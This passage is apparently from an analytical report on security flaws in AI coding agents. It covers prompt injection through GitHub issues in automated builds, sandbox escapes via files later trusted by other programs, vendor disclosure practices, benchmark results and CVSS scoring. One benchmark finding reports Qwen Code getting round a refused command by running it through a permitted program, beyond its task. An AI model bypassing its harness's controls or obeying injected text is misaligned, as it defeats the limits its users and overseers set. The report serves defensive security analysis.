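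Google's advisory credits Meged and Lisichkin, while the CVE record credits Meged and Devansh Batham. Perhaps Google credited only those who had reported the narrower flaw, but neither text includes an explanation. The CVE record lists a severity score of 10 under the newest version of CVSS, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) also lists a score of 7.8 under an older version. On the day of publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no known exploitation.

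The delay probably mattered little to projects that let the integration install the newest Gemini CLI, which it does by default. Projects that had pinned a particular version needed someone to tell them to upgrade. Those that tracked flaws only by CVE number did not learn of this one until June.

### Three companies' own repositories

In August 2026 Meged presented the wider research at Black Hat USA, a large security conference. Meged had attacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own public repositories, using the default configurations. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, points out that the companies therefore could not blame a careless user.

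An attacker could start each attack by posting one issue from an account with no rights in the repository. At Anthropic and Google, the issue led to code running on the build machine, and at OpenAI it let the attacker take over the agent's next run. Meged found the same kind of mistake in all three harnesses. One part of the program marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that mark to do something more powerful than the original check covered.

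Wysopal draws a related lesson from a different Black Hat talk, which described harnesses that carried out tool calls because they had the right format, without establishing that the model had made them. Wysopal recommends establishing authority at the point where the action happens. In an interactive session, a person can sometimes catch this kind of mistake by noticing an odd request, but in a build only the harness's own checks can catch it.

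After Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub integration, Meged found a second, and after another fix, a third. Only the third, which could leak an access key through a public website's download counts, received a CVE record (CVE-2026-54316). 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*, reports Anthropic's caveat that an attacker must first get untrusted content into Claude Code's context, the material the model reads. This requirement limits attackers on a developer's laptop, but in a build that sorts public issues, anyone can meet it by opening an issue.

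One of the earlier flaws let a harmful command pass the harness's 23 checks. 송 writes that it has no CVE record and no published version that fixes it, but Witts writes that the companies have patched everything. Both could be right if Anthropic changed the product without announcing which version contained the fix. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, also reports that Anthropic released several patches before it assigned a CVE number.

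### OpenAI's answer

The Codex finding received no CVE record. OpenAI's repository had a workflow that ran Codex twice on the same copy of the project's files. An issue filed by a stranger could influence the first run, which could write an instruction file. The second run, which had more privileges, loaded that file as guidance from the project.

Novee told 송 that OpenAI's position was that the sandbox had behaved exactly as documented. This seems correct about the sandbox itself. Codex wrote in the project folder, where it had permission to write, and nothing crossed the sandbox's boundary. By OpenClaw's test for prompt injection, no promised control had failed.

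But the sandbox limited only where Codex could write, not how much authority a later run would give to what it found there. The next run had more privileges, and when it loaded the file, it treated a stranger's text as the project's own instructions. This made Codex a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

OpenAI's later changes suggest that it saw the problem. It now separates the two runs into different jobs and gives Codex a read-only sandbox without administrator rights. It also added a warning to its guidance that authors should treat instruction files in a repository as untrusted input, and it recommends running Codex as the last step of a job. These are sensible precautions, but the warning was not in the documentation before the report. Meged advises anyone deploying an agent to "read the defaults, not the documentation".

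The changes were to OpenAI's own workflow and guidance, so there is no new version of Codex for other projects to install. Underhill reports the researchers' warning that organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable. Their security tools probably won't find the problem, because scanners look for advisories attached to particular versions, and a copy of OpenAI's old workflow has none to match. Wysopal describes the same blind spot with Strands, an AWS toolkit that can run a tool without calling the model if an application passes it a manipulated message history. AWS documents this behaviour and tells developers to protect the history, but there is no advisory for scanners to match.

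OpenAI can therefore defend its decision not to treat this as a flaw in the sandbox, but Codex users still needed a warning. OpenAI could have warned them in an advisory about the workflow without conceding that the sandbox was flawed.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a finding called Comment and Control. An outsider could make an agent in an automated build reveal the build's credentials by putting text in a proposed change, an issue or a comment. The problem affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI integration and GitHub's Copilot agent.

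Anthropic paid $100 for the report, GitHub $500 and Google $1,337. None of the three issued a CVE record or a security advisory for it. Google published its Gemini CLI advisory in the same month, but that advisory credits other researchers and does not mention Comment and Control.

A bounty rewards the researcher, while an advisory tells users that they may need to act. A company can pay for a report and still maintain, without contradicting itself, that its product worked as promised, and the small sums might reflect that view. But the payments make it hard to argue that the reports were worthless, and they gave the affected projects no information. Projects that had pinned an integration to a particular version were again the worst off, since they would not automatically receive an unannounced fix.

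In both Google's advisory and Comment and Control, an outsider's contribution could lead an agent in a build to harm the project that ran it. Google published a maximum score and a new trust rule for the first, but for Comment and Control it paid $1,337 and gave no public notice. The type of flaw may partly explain the difference. The advisory concerned faults in the harness, which Google could repair in a numbered version, while Comment and Control relied on prompt injection, which no company can reliably prevent. That justifies describing the two differently, but it isn't a good reason to tell users about only one, because a project can respond to either by taking credentials away from the agent.

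### Who answers for the default

A headless run involves up to three parties. One company makes the agent. Someone, often the same company, packages it as a build integration, which determines what text the agent receives and how it starts. The project writes the workflow that uses the integration.

The case for holding a project's maintainers responsible is that only they know what is at stake. They choose which credentials the build can reach, and they know whether their contributors are colleagues or strangers. They may also have chosen to let strangers start the agent. According to Cyber Security News' *Researchers Hack Google’s Gemini CLI Through Prompt Injections in GitHub Actions*, the integrations for Claude Code and Codex have options that allow this, and enabling them increases the risk.

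Some mistakes are also in the workflow itself, whichever agent it uses. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes how somebody posted at least 83 issues, proposed changes and comments containing hidden commands to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September. The commands could run only where a workflow copied a stranger's text directly into shell code. The security company Radware found evidence that they had run in two cases. No change to a coding agent would have protected those two projects, but the people who wrote the workflows could have avoided the problem.

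A project's maintainers may reply that they wrote very little of their workflow. Many people copy an example and change a few names, so in practice whoever wrote the example has made most of the security decisions. This is the best argument for holding the integration's maker responsible. The integration's maker knows the agent will run in a build with nobody watching, while the agent's maker may not, and can keep credentials away from the steps that read strangers' text. Several of the flaws were in integrations. Microsoft's finding and Meged's three Claude Code flaws concerned Anthropic's GitHub integration, and Google had to release new versions of both its integration and Gemini CLI.

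The argument against the agent's maker is that the harness can detect when it has no way to ask a question, and if it then proceeds as though someone had said yes, the maker has supplied the consent. This is a particular problem for Anthropic's view, because in a headless run there may have been no trust decision. A maker can also protect many projects at once, including those whose developers never thought about the problem, as Google did with version 0.39.1.

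Meged's tests only partly help to choose between these answers. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could not safely deploy their own agents with default settings, it's unreasonable to expect a volunteer maintainer to do better. Daelman's count of large companies supports the same conclusion. But in its own repositories, each of the three companies was maker, integrator and workflow author. The tests therefore rule out ignorance of the product as an excuse, but do not show which role was at fault.

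Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect, because public projects publish their workflow files. Researchers could count how many vulnerable projects had copied the integration maker's example unchanged and how many had loosened its restrictions themselves. If most had copied it unchanged, the maker would bear most of the responsibility. Researchers could also run the same workflow with several agents in a test repository. The likely cause would be an agent's default if the attack succeeded against only that agent, and the integration or the workflow if it succeeded against all of them.

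Since April, Google has required projects to declare a folder trusted before Gemini CLI will load their settings. Projects' file histories show when they added the declaration and what else they changed, so they offer another test of whether the new default made maintainers consider the risk. It did if most projects that accept strangers' contributions also restricted the agent's commands and credentials. If they added only the declaration, they are about as exposed as before, though Google can cite the declaration in answer to the next complaint.

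Until someone does this work, the agent's maker has the weakest excuse when its software treats no answer as consent. A project that explicitly declares its trust in strangers' contributions takes on much more of the responsibility, provided the maker has explained what that declaration permits and the controls it recommends work. Before version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI would not have met the second condition, even for a project that had read all of Google's advice.

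## What a sandbox promises and when an escape counts

When nobody is there to answer a prompt, the sandbox may be the only limit on the damage an agent can do. A sandbox should also cause fewer disputes than a prompt, because it does not depend on what the user understood. But sandboxes differ in how much of the agent they confine, and an agent can often cause harm outside one without breaking through it. Whether an escape counts as a vulnerability therefore depends on what the maker promised.

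### Four sandboxes compared

Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as a boundary that the operating system enforces around shell commands. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describe the sandbox limits for three other agents. These are user guides, not servicing policies like Microsoft's, so readers have to infer which failures each company would fix.

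| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | Yes | Yes, for shell commands that can work inside it | No, the user turns it on |
| Where commands can write | Project folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | Project folder and temporary folders | Project folder and temporary folders | Project folder |
| What they can read | Most of the computer, including credential files | Most of the computer | Files outside the project too, except protected ones | Most of the computer |
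| Network | Each new site needs approval | Off | A built-in list of common development sites, plus any the user adds | Open |
| Programs that a command starts | Confined | Confined | Confined | Confined in the container options |
| What stays outside | File and web tools, MCP servers, hooks | Commands that the user or a rule allows out | MCP and web calls, commands that need wider access | Loading of configuration, if only individual tools are sandboxed |
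| Stated limits | "Not a complete isolation boundary"; does not inspect encrypted traffic by default | Reduces but cannot rule out some tricks with network addresses | The classifier that reviews other calls can make mistakes | Reduces risks without eliminating them |

The file and network entries for Gemini CLI describe its default profile on macOS. Google also offers stricter profiles and several kinds of container. The Codex entries reflect OpenAI's documentation as of June 2026.

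In the calendar example, Codex would have blocked the test's write to the home folder by default. Claude Code would have allowed it unless the developer had turned on the sandbox. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only inside the Linux subsystem.

Even when Claude Code's built-in sandbox is on, MCP servers and hooks run outside it with the user's full access, so it would not have contained the servers in TrustFall or on the stranger's branch. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says this sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs. For those it recommends putting the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or a broader version of the sandbox, much as Pi's developers do.

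Coding agents can also run some commands outside their sandboxes. If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. The user decides in manual mode and the classifier decides in auto mode, but a rule that already permits the command also permits the rerun. Cursor sends such reruns to its own classifier. An administrator or user can disable these reruns in Claude Code, but by default the sandbox's protection depends partly on the same approvals that people tend to give without looking. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless a setting makes it stop instead.

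Anthropic has become more cautious in describing what its sandbox achieves. The company introduced the feature in *Beyond permission prompts*, which said sandboxing ensures that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". In May 2026, the company's *Sandboxing* still said the sandbox "ensures your system remains secure" if an attacker manipulates the agent. The current documentation says sandboxing reduces risk, and tells users to review its limitations before relying on it as a hard security control.

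The newer wording is more accurate, since a sandbox that leaves hooks and file tools outside could never have isolated every injection. But it also makes it harder to tell exactly what is promised. OpenAI's *Sandbox* is more direct, calling the sandbox "the boundary" that lets Codex act without unrestricted access to the machine. A researcher who gets a command past that boundary can cite this sentence as the claim the escape contradicts.

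### Bugs in the enforcement code

An escape is easiest to classify when the maker said a control would block something and a programming error let it through. The maker has broken a promise and can fix the code.

OpenAI accepted a report of a flaw of this kind in Codex. According to Techzine, Codex kept a list of commands it treated as harmless and recognised one Git command by name alone, although some of the command's options could make changes. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty. A CVE number was still pending in July 2026.

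Makers do not always recognise a broken promise at first. Cursor rejected the reports behind CVE-2026-50548 and CVE-2026-50549, then reopened them and fixed both flaws. CVE-2026-50549 covers Cursor's part of GhostApproval, in which an edit made through a symbolic link changed a file outside the project folder. Cursor's documentation now lists a protection that stops the agent from automatically changing files outside the project. A check cannot provide that protection if it looks only at where a link is stored and not at where it points. At least for a product that says it confines edits, GhostApproval is therefore easier to judge as a failure to confine them than as a question of informed consent.

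### Permitted channels

A sandbox must leave some openings for commands to work, and an injected instruction can make the agent send something harmful through one of them. The operating system is still enforcing its rules correctly when this happens, so whether it counts as a vulnerability depends on who made the opening and whether they knew the risk.

The usual example of a documented limit is data theft through an approved website. Claude Code's sandbox checks the domain a command contacts but by default does not read the encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain can give data a way out, so it has not broken a promise if a developer allows one and loses source code through it.

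The same loss would have been harder to dismiss in May, when Anthropic stated on its page that a manipulated agent "cannot exfiltrate data to attacker-controlled servers". A researcher could have quoted that statement, although Anthropic could have replied by quoting a warning further down the page that described how such exfiltration could happen.

A less forgivable version of the problem involved Docker, a widely used program for running containers. Pillar Security found that Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI could use a privileged Docker service outside their sandboxes to run code on the computer. Techzine reports that the companies have fixed this. Anthropic's documentation describes access to this service as a setting that users can turn on, and warns that it effectively gives the agent access to the whole machine.

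The same channel was a vulnerability in three products and is a documented choice in a fourth. The two classifications are consistent if the user has to open the channel and can read beforehand what it exposes. A maker that leaves it open by default can't say that the user accepted the risk.

### Agents that change their own limits

Most harnesses store their rules in ordinary files, often inside the project folder where the agent is supposed to work. If a sandboxed command can edit those files, it may be able to remove the sandbox's limits the next time the harness restarts.

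Makers of coding agents have anticipated escapes through configuration files. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its settings, hooks and MCP server definitions, even inside folders where commands can otherwise write, and users cannot exempt individual files. Codex makes its configuration folder read-only, and Cursor protects its own sensitive configuration files. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit these files could grant itself permissions or add a program that runs outside the sandbox, so an escape by this route breaks a promise about what the sandbox prevents.

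Anthropic treated a sandbox escape as a vulnerability in CVE-2026-25725. According to the public record, a gap in Claude Code's Linux sandbox let a command create a missing settings file, which Claude Code would apply outside the sandbox the next time it started. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. The current Linux sandbox puts an empty read-only file wherever a protected file is missing and removes it when the command finishes.

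Users can still give up this protection. Claude Code lets them turn off the limits on files while keeping those on the network, and warns that commands could then widen their own access on the next run. A project's settings cannot make that change, so a stranger's repository cannot turn off the file limits for the user.

OpenClaw's main session has no such protection by default. In their IBM Research paper *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) reviewed OpenClaw's design as of February 2026 and noted that injected text could in theory lead it to rewrite its own configuration or code and switch off its defences. They consider this an unavoidable result of letting an agent act as the user, not an implementation bug. OpenClaw's developers did publish an advisory when a manipulated model got past their guard on certain settings, because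 they regarded that guard as an explicit boundary.

### Files that a trusted program uses later

Pillar Security argues that most escapes don't require a flaw in the sandbox itself. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes escapes and bypasses in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. Almost all of them worked in two steps: the agent wrote a file, and software that the sandbox did not confine later executed that file or relied on it. The sandbox didn't block the write because the agent was allowed to write there.

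The attack on OpenAI's own build also worked this way, so OpenAI could reply that the sandbox had behaved as documented. Pillar's answer to that kind of defence is that the damage an agent can do extends to everything it can write that the computer later trusts, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

Taken literally, that would make every sandbox a failure, because the agent's job is to write code that somebody will eventually run. If the developer runs the corrected calendar program in an ordinary terminal, the agent's code runs with the developer's permissions. No maker could promise to prevent this and still sell a useful product.

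The maker of a sandbox could make a narrower promise that excludes programs the developer deliberately runs, since the maker cannot make that decision for the developer. An escape should still count as a vulnerability when the editor or harness picks up a file automatically, perhaps to scan the project or load a tool. In that case nobody chose to use the file, and the maker controls both the sandbox and the program that trusted its output.

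Programs from other companies are an intermediate case. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all stop sandboxed commands from changing a project's Git settings. Their makers don't produce Git, but they have accepted some responsibility for what it does later. A list of protected files can cover only the dangers its author has thought of, though, and developers install new tools all the time.

Companies gave Pillar different answers. Cursor has a CVE record, CVE-2026-48124, for a flaw that let commands run outside the sandbox. ThreatCluster's *Sandbox Escapes Affect Major AI Coding Tools* dates it to 15 June 2026 and lists the fix as version 3.0.0. The Next Web reports that Google classified two findings in Antigravity as valid security vulnerabilities, lowered their severity because it thought they were hard to exploit, and did not patch them. One bypassed Seatbelt, macOS's built-in sandboxing system.

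In terms of Microsoft's criteria for Windows, Google in effect accepted that the flaws crossed a boundary but not that they were serious enough to fix. That position is legitimate and more informative than calling the behaviour intended, but it left Antigravity users with a boundary that Google knew how to cross and had not repaired. Pillar objects that the attacks only required a developer to trust a malicious repository, which it considers an everyday risk with these tools.

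### What HarnessSecurity-Bench measured

Individual flaws show that a control can fail, but not how much it protects people the rest of the time. Zhu, Huang and colleagues tried to measure that protection in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (October 2026) by switching the controls in real products on and off.

They first surveyed 40 harnesses for ten kinds of control, including network isolation, lists of permitted commands and project trust, which gave 400 cases to check. Human researchers and three language models examined documentation and source code. They confirmed that the control existed in 205 cases and was absent in 83, but couldn't resolve the other 112. For closed-source products, 53 percent of cases were unresolved. If specialists can't find out whether a control exists, ordinary users can hardly know what the maker promises. Of the controls that existed, 109 were off by default.

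Zhu and colleagues wrote 23 programming tasks and planted misleading material in each task's environment, leaving the user's request unchanged. In one task, the user asks for a program that retries failed jobs, and the project's maintenance notes falsely list emptying a queue as a necessary step. The researchers then automatically checked files, databases and network records to see whether the agent had done the work and whether the attack had taken effect.

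The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, GitHub Copilot and gptme, an open-source agent. All used the same model, GLM-5.2. Zhu and colleagues ran each combination of task, agent and setting ten times, for 2,500 runs in total. The table shows the percentage of checks, not of whole attacks or tasks, and covers the agents they could test in both settings.

| Control | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
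|---|---:|---:|
| Network isolation | 57.1 → 0.8 | 90.9 → 66.4 |
| Read-only mode | 8.3 → 0.8 | 69.8 → 35.8 |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0 → 46.9 | 81.6 → 81.9 |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1 → 50.0 | 99.2 → 97.7 |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7 → 1.3 | 94.6 → 99.8 |
| Permissions for MCP tools | 82.2 → 54.2 | 73.3 → 73.9 |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3 → 40.3 | 100 → 80.0 |
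| Filter for prompt injection (gptme only) | 26.7 → 23.3 | 85.0 → 83.1 |
| Automatic approval | 29.2 → 95.6 | 77.1 → 95.4 |

Network isolation gave almost complete protection but prevented a lot of work, nearly all of it steps that needed the network. In one task, Claude Code could not download the software library the user had asked for, which also prevented an attack hidden in the installation. Checks on local code hardly changed, so Zechner's complaint that an agent without a network is mostly useless goes too far. Zechner is right, though, that for tasks that depend on outside services, the same restriction both provides the protection and obstructs the work.

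When projects were treated as untrusted, only Gemini CLI failed task checks, because it refused to start in untrusted folders. The other four agents passed every task check, while the share of attack checks that succeeded fell from 75.8 to 50.4 percent. Treating a project as untrusted therefore need not stop people from working, but it leaves much of the danger in place.

The list of forbidden commands worked remarkably well and even improved the agent's work, because some attacks had spoiled the files the user wanted. The result probably overstates the protection such a list gives, since Zhu and colleagues chose both the attacks and the settings under test, whereas a real attacker can look for a command that the list omits. A list of permitted commands can also be bypassed. When Qwen Code's harness refused to run an unauthorised program, the agent ran it through another program that was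 on the list. The agent had already finished the legitimate checks, so the user's task did not require this.

Averages also hide large differences between products. Limits on file locations stopped every attack check in Codex and gptme, but made no difference in Claude Code, where 39 of 40 succeeded whether the control was on or off. In Codex, the setting was the operating-system sandbox. Claude Code has separate controls for file tools and shell commands, so its result may depend heavily on which of them was on. Thirty-nine successes would be a serious breach of Anthropic's promise if the sandbox was on, but would be consistent with the documentation if the control was a rule that covers only file tools.

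One successful attack proves that an agent can cross a security boundary in a given configuration, but a series of failed attacks is much weaker evidence that it can't, since the next attacker may try something else. Success rates also can't establish whether the maker had promised to enforce that boundary. Only the maker's documentation or its response to reports can settle that.

The figures for automatic approval need careful reading because, when approval was required, a second language model answered the requests instead of a person. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so human reviewers might do considerably worse than the 29.2 percent in the table suggests.

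The experiment was artificial in other ways too. GLM-5.2 may be easier or harder to mislead than the models people normally use in these products, and Zhu and colleagues caution that using another model could change both the attack rates and the apparent benefit of a control. Each control had only two to four tasks of its own, so comparing one row with another is risky. The services were simulated, and the experiment did not include Cursor or other closed-source products. The results are best read as evidence about particular settings, not as a ranking of the agents.

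### IBM's tests of two proprietary products

Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research studied the kind of product that HarnessSecurity-Bench left out. Most earlier research had covered open-source agents, and the IBM team wanted to know whether companies with stricter reviews avoided the same weaknesses. In May 2026 they reported on two penetration tests carried out in 2025. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. The paper does not name the products.

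The first product was an assistant that finds and repairs bugs reported on GitHub. Anyone who could open an issue could hide instructions in it, which the assistant would read when a project owner asked it to look at the issue. The testers used this to corrupt its proposed fixes and then to run code on the machine that hosted it. The assistant had a list of permitted commands, but some of them could start other commands, as in the Qwen Code case. Its container was poorly isolated, and from inside it the testers could reach storage that held copies of other customers' repositories.

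The development team believed that a user who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues reply that the user could not see the instructions, and conclude that user approval is "not a reliable security boundary". The finding about storage is an even better answer, because the owner of one project might consent to risks in that project but could not consent for everyone else whose code was in the same storage.

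The second product let customers build and run their own agents on the company's servers. Running code was part of the service, so the testers did not count a customer's ability to build and run a malicious agent as a flaw. They examined what such an agent could reach and found that the container had unrestricted network access and held internal certificates and system information. Data also remained in storage after a session ended, so one customer might have been able to see another's files.

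Eykholt and colleagues had access to the first product's source code, which they say saved time but was not essential. They tested a separate copy, with openly available models, to avoid disrupting the live service. Two products are too few to tell how common these weaknesses are, and the paper gives no success rates, severity scores or CVE numbers. The findings date from 2025, and the companies may have fixed the weaknesses since then.

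The tests show that where a sandbox runs changes who can expect it to protect them. On a laptop, an escaped agent mostly endangers the person who chose to run it, and the maker can argue about which risks that person accepted. On a shared server, it endangers other customers, who never accepted those risks. A hosting company may never have published a threat model for its agent, but its customers can reasonably expect it to keep their files separate.

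## Why the same flaw gets different severity scores

People can agree on the facts about a flaw and still disagree about how serious it is. Two scorers using the same version of CVSS rated what appears to be a single flaw in Pi at 6.3 and 4.4 out of 10. One flaw in Claude Code has scores of 6.0 and 9.1. Many security teams use these scores to decide what to fix first.

Some of the variation comes from scorers using different versions of CVSS, but most comes from their different judgements about who took part in the attack, where the attack came from and what the attacker gained. Agent makers and researchers disagree over similar questions when they debate security boundaries.

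### How CVSS 3.1 turns eight answers into a number

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. Under version 3.1, a scorer answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a base score.

| Question | Answers and their weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV): from where can someone exploit the flaw? | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical contact 0.2 |
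| Attack complexity (AC): does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR): what access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI): must somebody else take part? | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Scope (S): does the harm reach beyond what the flawed component controls? | Unchanged or changed; the answer selects the formula |
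| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A): how much of each is lost? | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

A record gives the answers as a string of letters called a vector, in which AV:N, for example, means that the attack vector is the network. When the scope is unchanged, the formula is:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
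- Base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

Exploitability can contribute at most 3.9 points and impact at most 5.9. If the impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack. If the scope is changed, the calculation uses a different impact formula, gives slightly higher weights to two of the answers about required privileges, and multiplies the total by 1.08.

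FIRST's specification does not justify these constants, but *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) explains where they came from. FIRST's specialists sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, and hired mathematicians then looked for an equation that reproduced the sorting. To test the result, Mell and colleagues asked 12 of the specialists who maintain CVSS to compare 66 vectors, which cover 90 percent of the vulnerabilities in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The official scores differed from the closest set of scores that fully agreed with the specialists' combined judgement by 0.13 points on average, and never by more than 0.40.

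This test shows that the formula reflects its maintainers' opinions, but not that those opinions are right. It also suggests that when two scores for the same flaw are two points apart, the difference probably comes from the scorers' inputs rather than the formula.

### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 has no comparable equation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how its specialists grouped about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets and judged which of any two sets was more severe. They ranked the sets with Elo, the method chess federations use to rank players, and spread the ranking over the scale from 0 to 10.

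Some of the questions also changed. Attack complexity now covers only the defences an attacker must overcome, and a new question, attack requirements (AT), covers conditions that must already exist on the target. User interaction can be passive, when someone triggers the attack without meaning to, or active, when they do something specific and deliberate. Scorers no longer rate scope, and instead rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to any other system. Evidence about whether anyone is exploiting a flaw can now lower its score much further.

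VulDB's record of the Pi flaw shows how much the CVSS version alone can change a score, because VulDB gave equivalent answers under both versions. In the copy held by the vulnerability database GCVE, the base score is 6.3 under version 3.1 and 5.3 under version 4.0. VulDB also noted that the available exploit was a proof of concept, which alone would reduce the 3.1 score to 6.0 but reduces the 4.0 score to 2.1. The same assessment can therefore be rated "medium" under one version and "low" under the other.

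### The two Pi records

VulDB's record, CVE-2026-5556, and the later one from Pi's developers, CVE-2026-54325, almost certainly describe the same behaviour. VulDB's brief text reports code injection in the part of Pi that finds and loads extensions, in versions up to 0.58.4, and doesn't mention trust. The developers' text, which OSV also carries, covers every version before 0.79.0 and describes Pi loading a repository's extensions and other project configuration without first asking the user to trust it. The developers' record is a little broader, since some of that configuration isn't code. Neither record refers to the other, and they place the flaw in different categories of weakness.

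Both scorers used CVSS 3.1 and rated the attack complexity low, the scope unchanged, and the losses of confidentiality and integrity low. They disagreed on the other four base metrics.

| Question | VulDB | Pi's developers | The disputed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Local | Whether a downloaded repository is still an attack over the network |
| Privileges required | Low | None | Whether the stranger needs some access to begin with |
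| User interaction | None | Required | Whether starting Pi in the stranger's folder counts as taking part |
| Availability | Low | None | Whether the stranger's code can also disrupt the user's work |

The arithmetic is as follows:

- VulDB: exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835, and impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78) = 3.373. The total of 6.208 rounds up to 6.3.
- Pi's developers: exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835, and impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.78) = 2.514. The total of 4.349 rounds up to 4.4.

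The disagreements about privileges and user interaction cancel out, because VulDB multiplies by 0.62 for privileges and 0.85 for user interaction, while the developers multiply by 0.85 and 0.62. The choice between a network and a local attack vector accounts for 1.0 point of the difference in scores, and availability accounts for almost 0.9.

How much the stranger gained is the most important judgement, and the two scorers mostly agreed on it. If all three losses are rated high and the developers' other answers stay the same, impact becomes 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.873, and the total of 7.708 rounds up to a score of 7.8. That is 3.4 points above the developers' score, a considerably larger difference than all their disagreements with VulDB produced.

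NVD might have offered a third opinion, but by July 2026 it had not scored either record.

### A Claude Code flaw at 6.0 and 9.1

The flaw CVE-2026-54316 could leak data from Claude Code through a public website's download counts. Claude Code had approved the whole site in advance, including pages that outsiders controlled, so it did not ask the user before contacting them. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), lists a score of 6.0 under CVSS 4.0. The security company Intruder lists that score beside NVD's 9.1 under CVSS 3.1.

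GitLab lists another CVSS 3.1 vector, which helps separate the effect of the CVSS version from the effect of the assumptions. It closely matches Anthropic's answers and differs from NVD's in only two places.

| Scorer | Version | User interaction | Loss of integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.0 | Passive | None | 6.0 |
| GitLab's listing | 3.1 | Required | None | 6.5 |
| NVD | 3.1 | None | High | 9.1 |

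Moving from version 4.0 to 3.1 with similar assumptions adds about half a point. Changing the assumptions within version 3.1 adds another 2.6 points. Before rounding, the change in integrity adds 1.6 and the change in user interaction adds 1.1.

The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic also answered that the attack needs particular conditions, which version 3.1 doesn't ask about separately. A scorer could count them as high complexity, which would lower the score from 6.5 to 5.3. Either way, Anthropic's assumptions produce a medium score under version 3.1, while NVD's produce a critical one.

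NVD's integrity rating is hard to justify from the record, which describes data leaving the machine but not an attacker changing any. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that analysts assume the worst when a maker withholds details, but this record describes the flaw fairly fully, so the policy doesn't obviously apply. NVD's user interaction rating, which depends on what counts as a user when an agent does the work, is easier to defend.

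Organizations using the same version also disagreed. Cybersecurity Help's *Permissive List of Allowed Inputs in Claude Code* (2026) uses version 4.0, as Anthropic does, but assumes that the attacker needs some privileges and that no user has to take part. It rates the flaw as low.

### Who the user is when an agent acts

CVSS scores depend partly on whether someone other than the attacker must take part in the attack. With an ordinary program, this usually means a person clicks a link or opens a file. A coding agent opens files and follows links on the person's behalf, often hours after being asked to do something quite different.

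CVSS gives a flaw a lower score if exploiting it requires user interaction, but versions 3.1 and 4.0 differ on whether an agent's actions count. In version 3.1, FIRST counts participation by "a separate user (or user-initiated process)", and an agent that someone started fits that description well. In version 4.0, the rating is "none" when no "human user" other than the attacker has to interact. An agent is not a human user, so its actions alone should not lower the score.

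When someone uses Claude Code interactively, the flaw can be exploited only if they ask the agent to read the stranger's text, but in an automated build the stranger's own post can start the run. FIRST tells scorers using version 3.1 to assume the configuration in which the attack works, which supports NVD's "none" for user interaction. Anthropic's "passive" fits interactive use. Under version 4.0, scorers can publish more than one base score when a flaw behaves differently on different platforms, but they must use the highest if they publish only one. FIRST probably did not have automated runs in mind, but two scores would have been more informative here than either one alone.

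A misleading permission prompt can lower a flaw's severity score, even if it gives the user no real chance to stop the attack. Suppose one agent edits the wrong file without asking, and another first shows a prompt that names the wrong file, as in GhostApproval. Under CVSS 4.0, a scorer could rate user interaction as passive in the first attack and active in the second, because the user deliberately approved something. The active rating would give the second attack a lower score.

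### Whether a downloaded repository is a local attack

FIRST's guidance supports the position of Pi's developers on this question. The version 4.0 guide reserves the network answer mainly for flaws in software that communicates over a network itself. A flaw in how a browser's own code handles what it receives is a network flaw, but if the browser downloads a malicious document and a separate program opens it, the flaw in that program is local. Downloading a repository with Git and then starting Pi in it resembles the second case.

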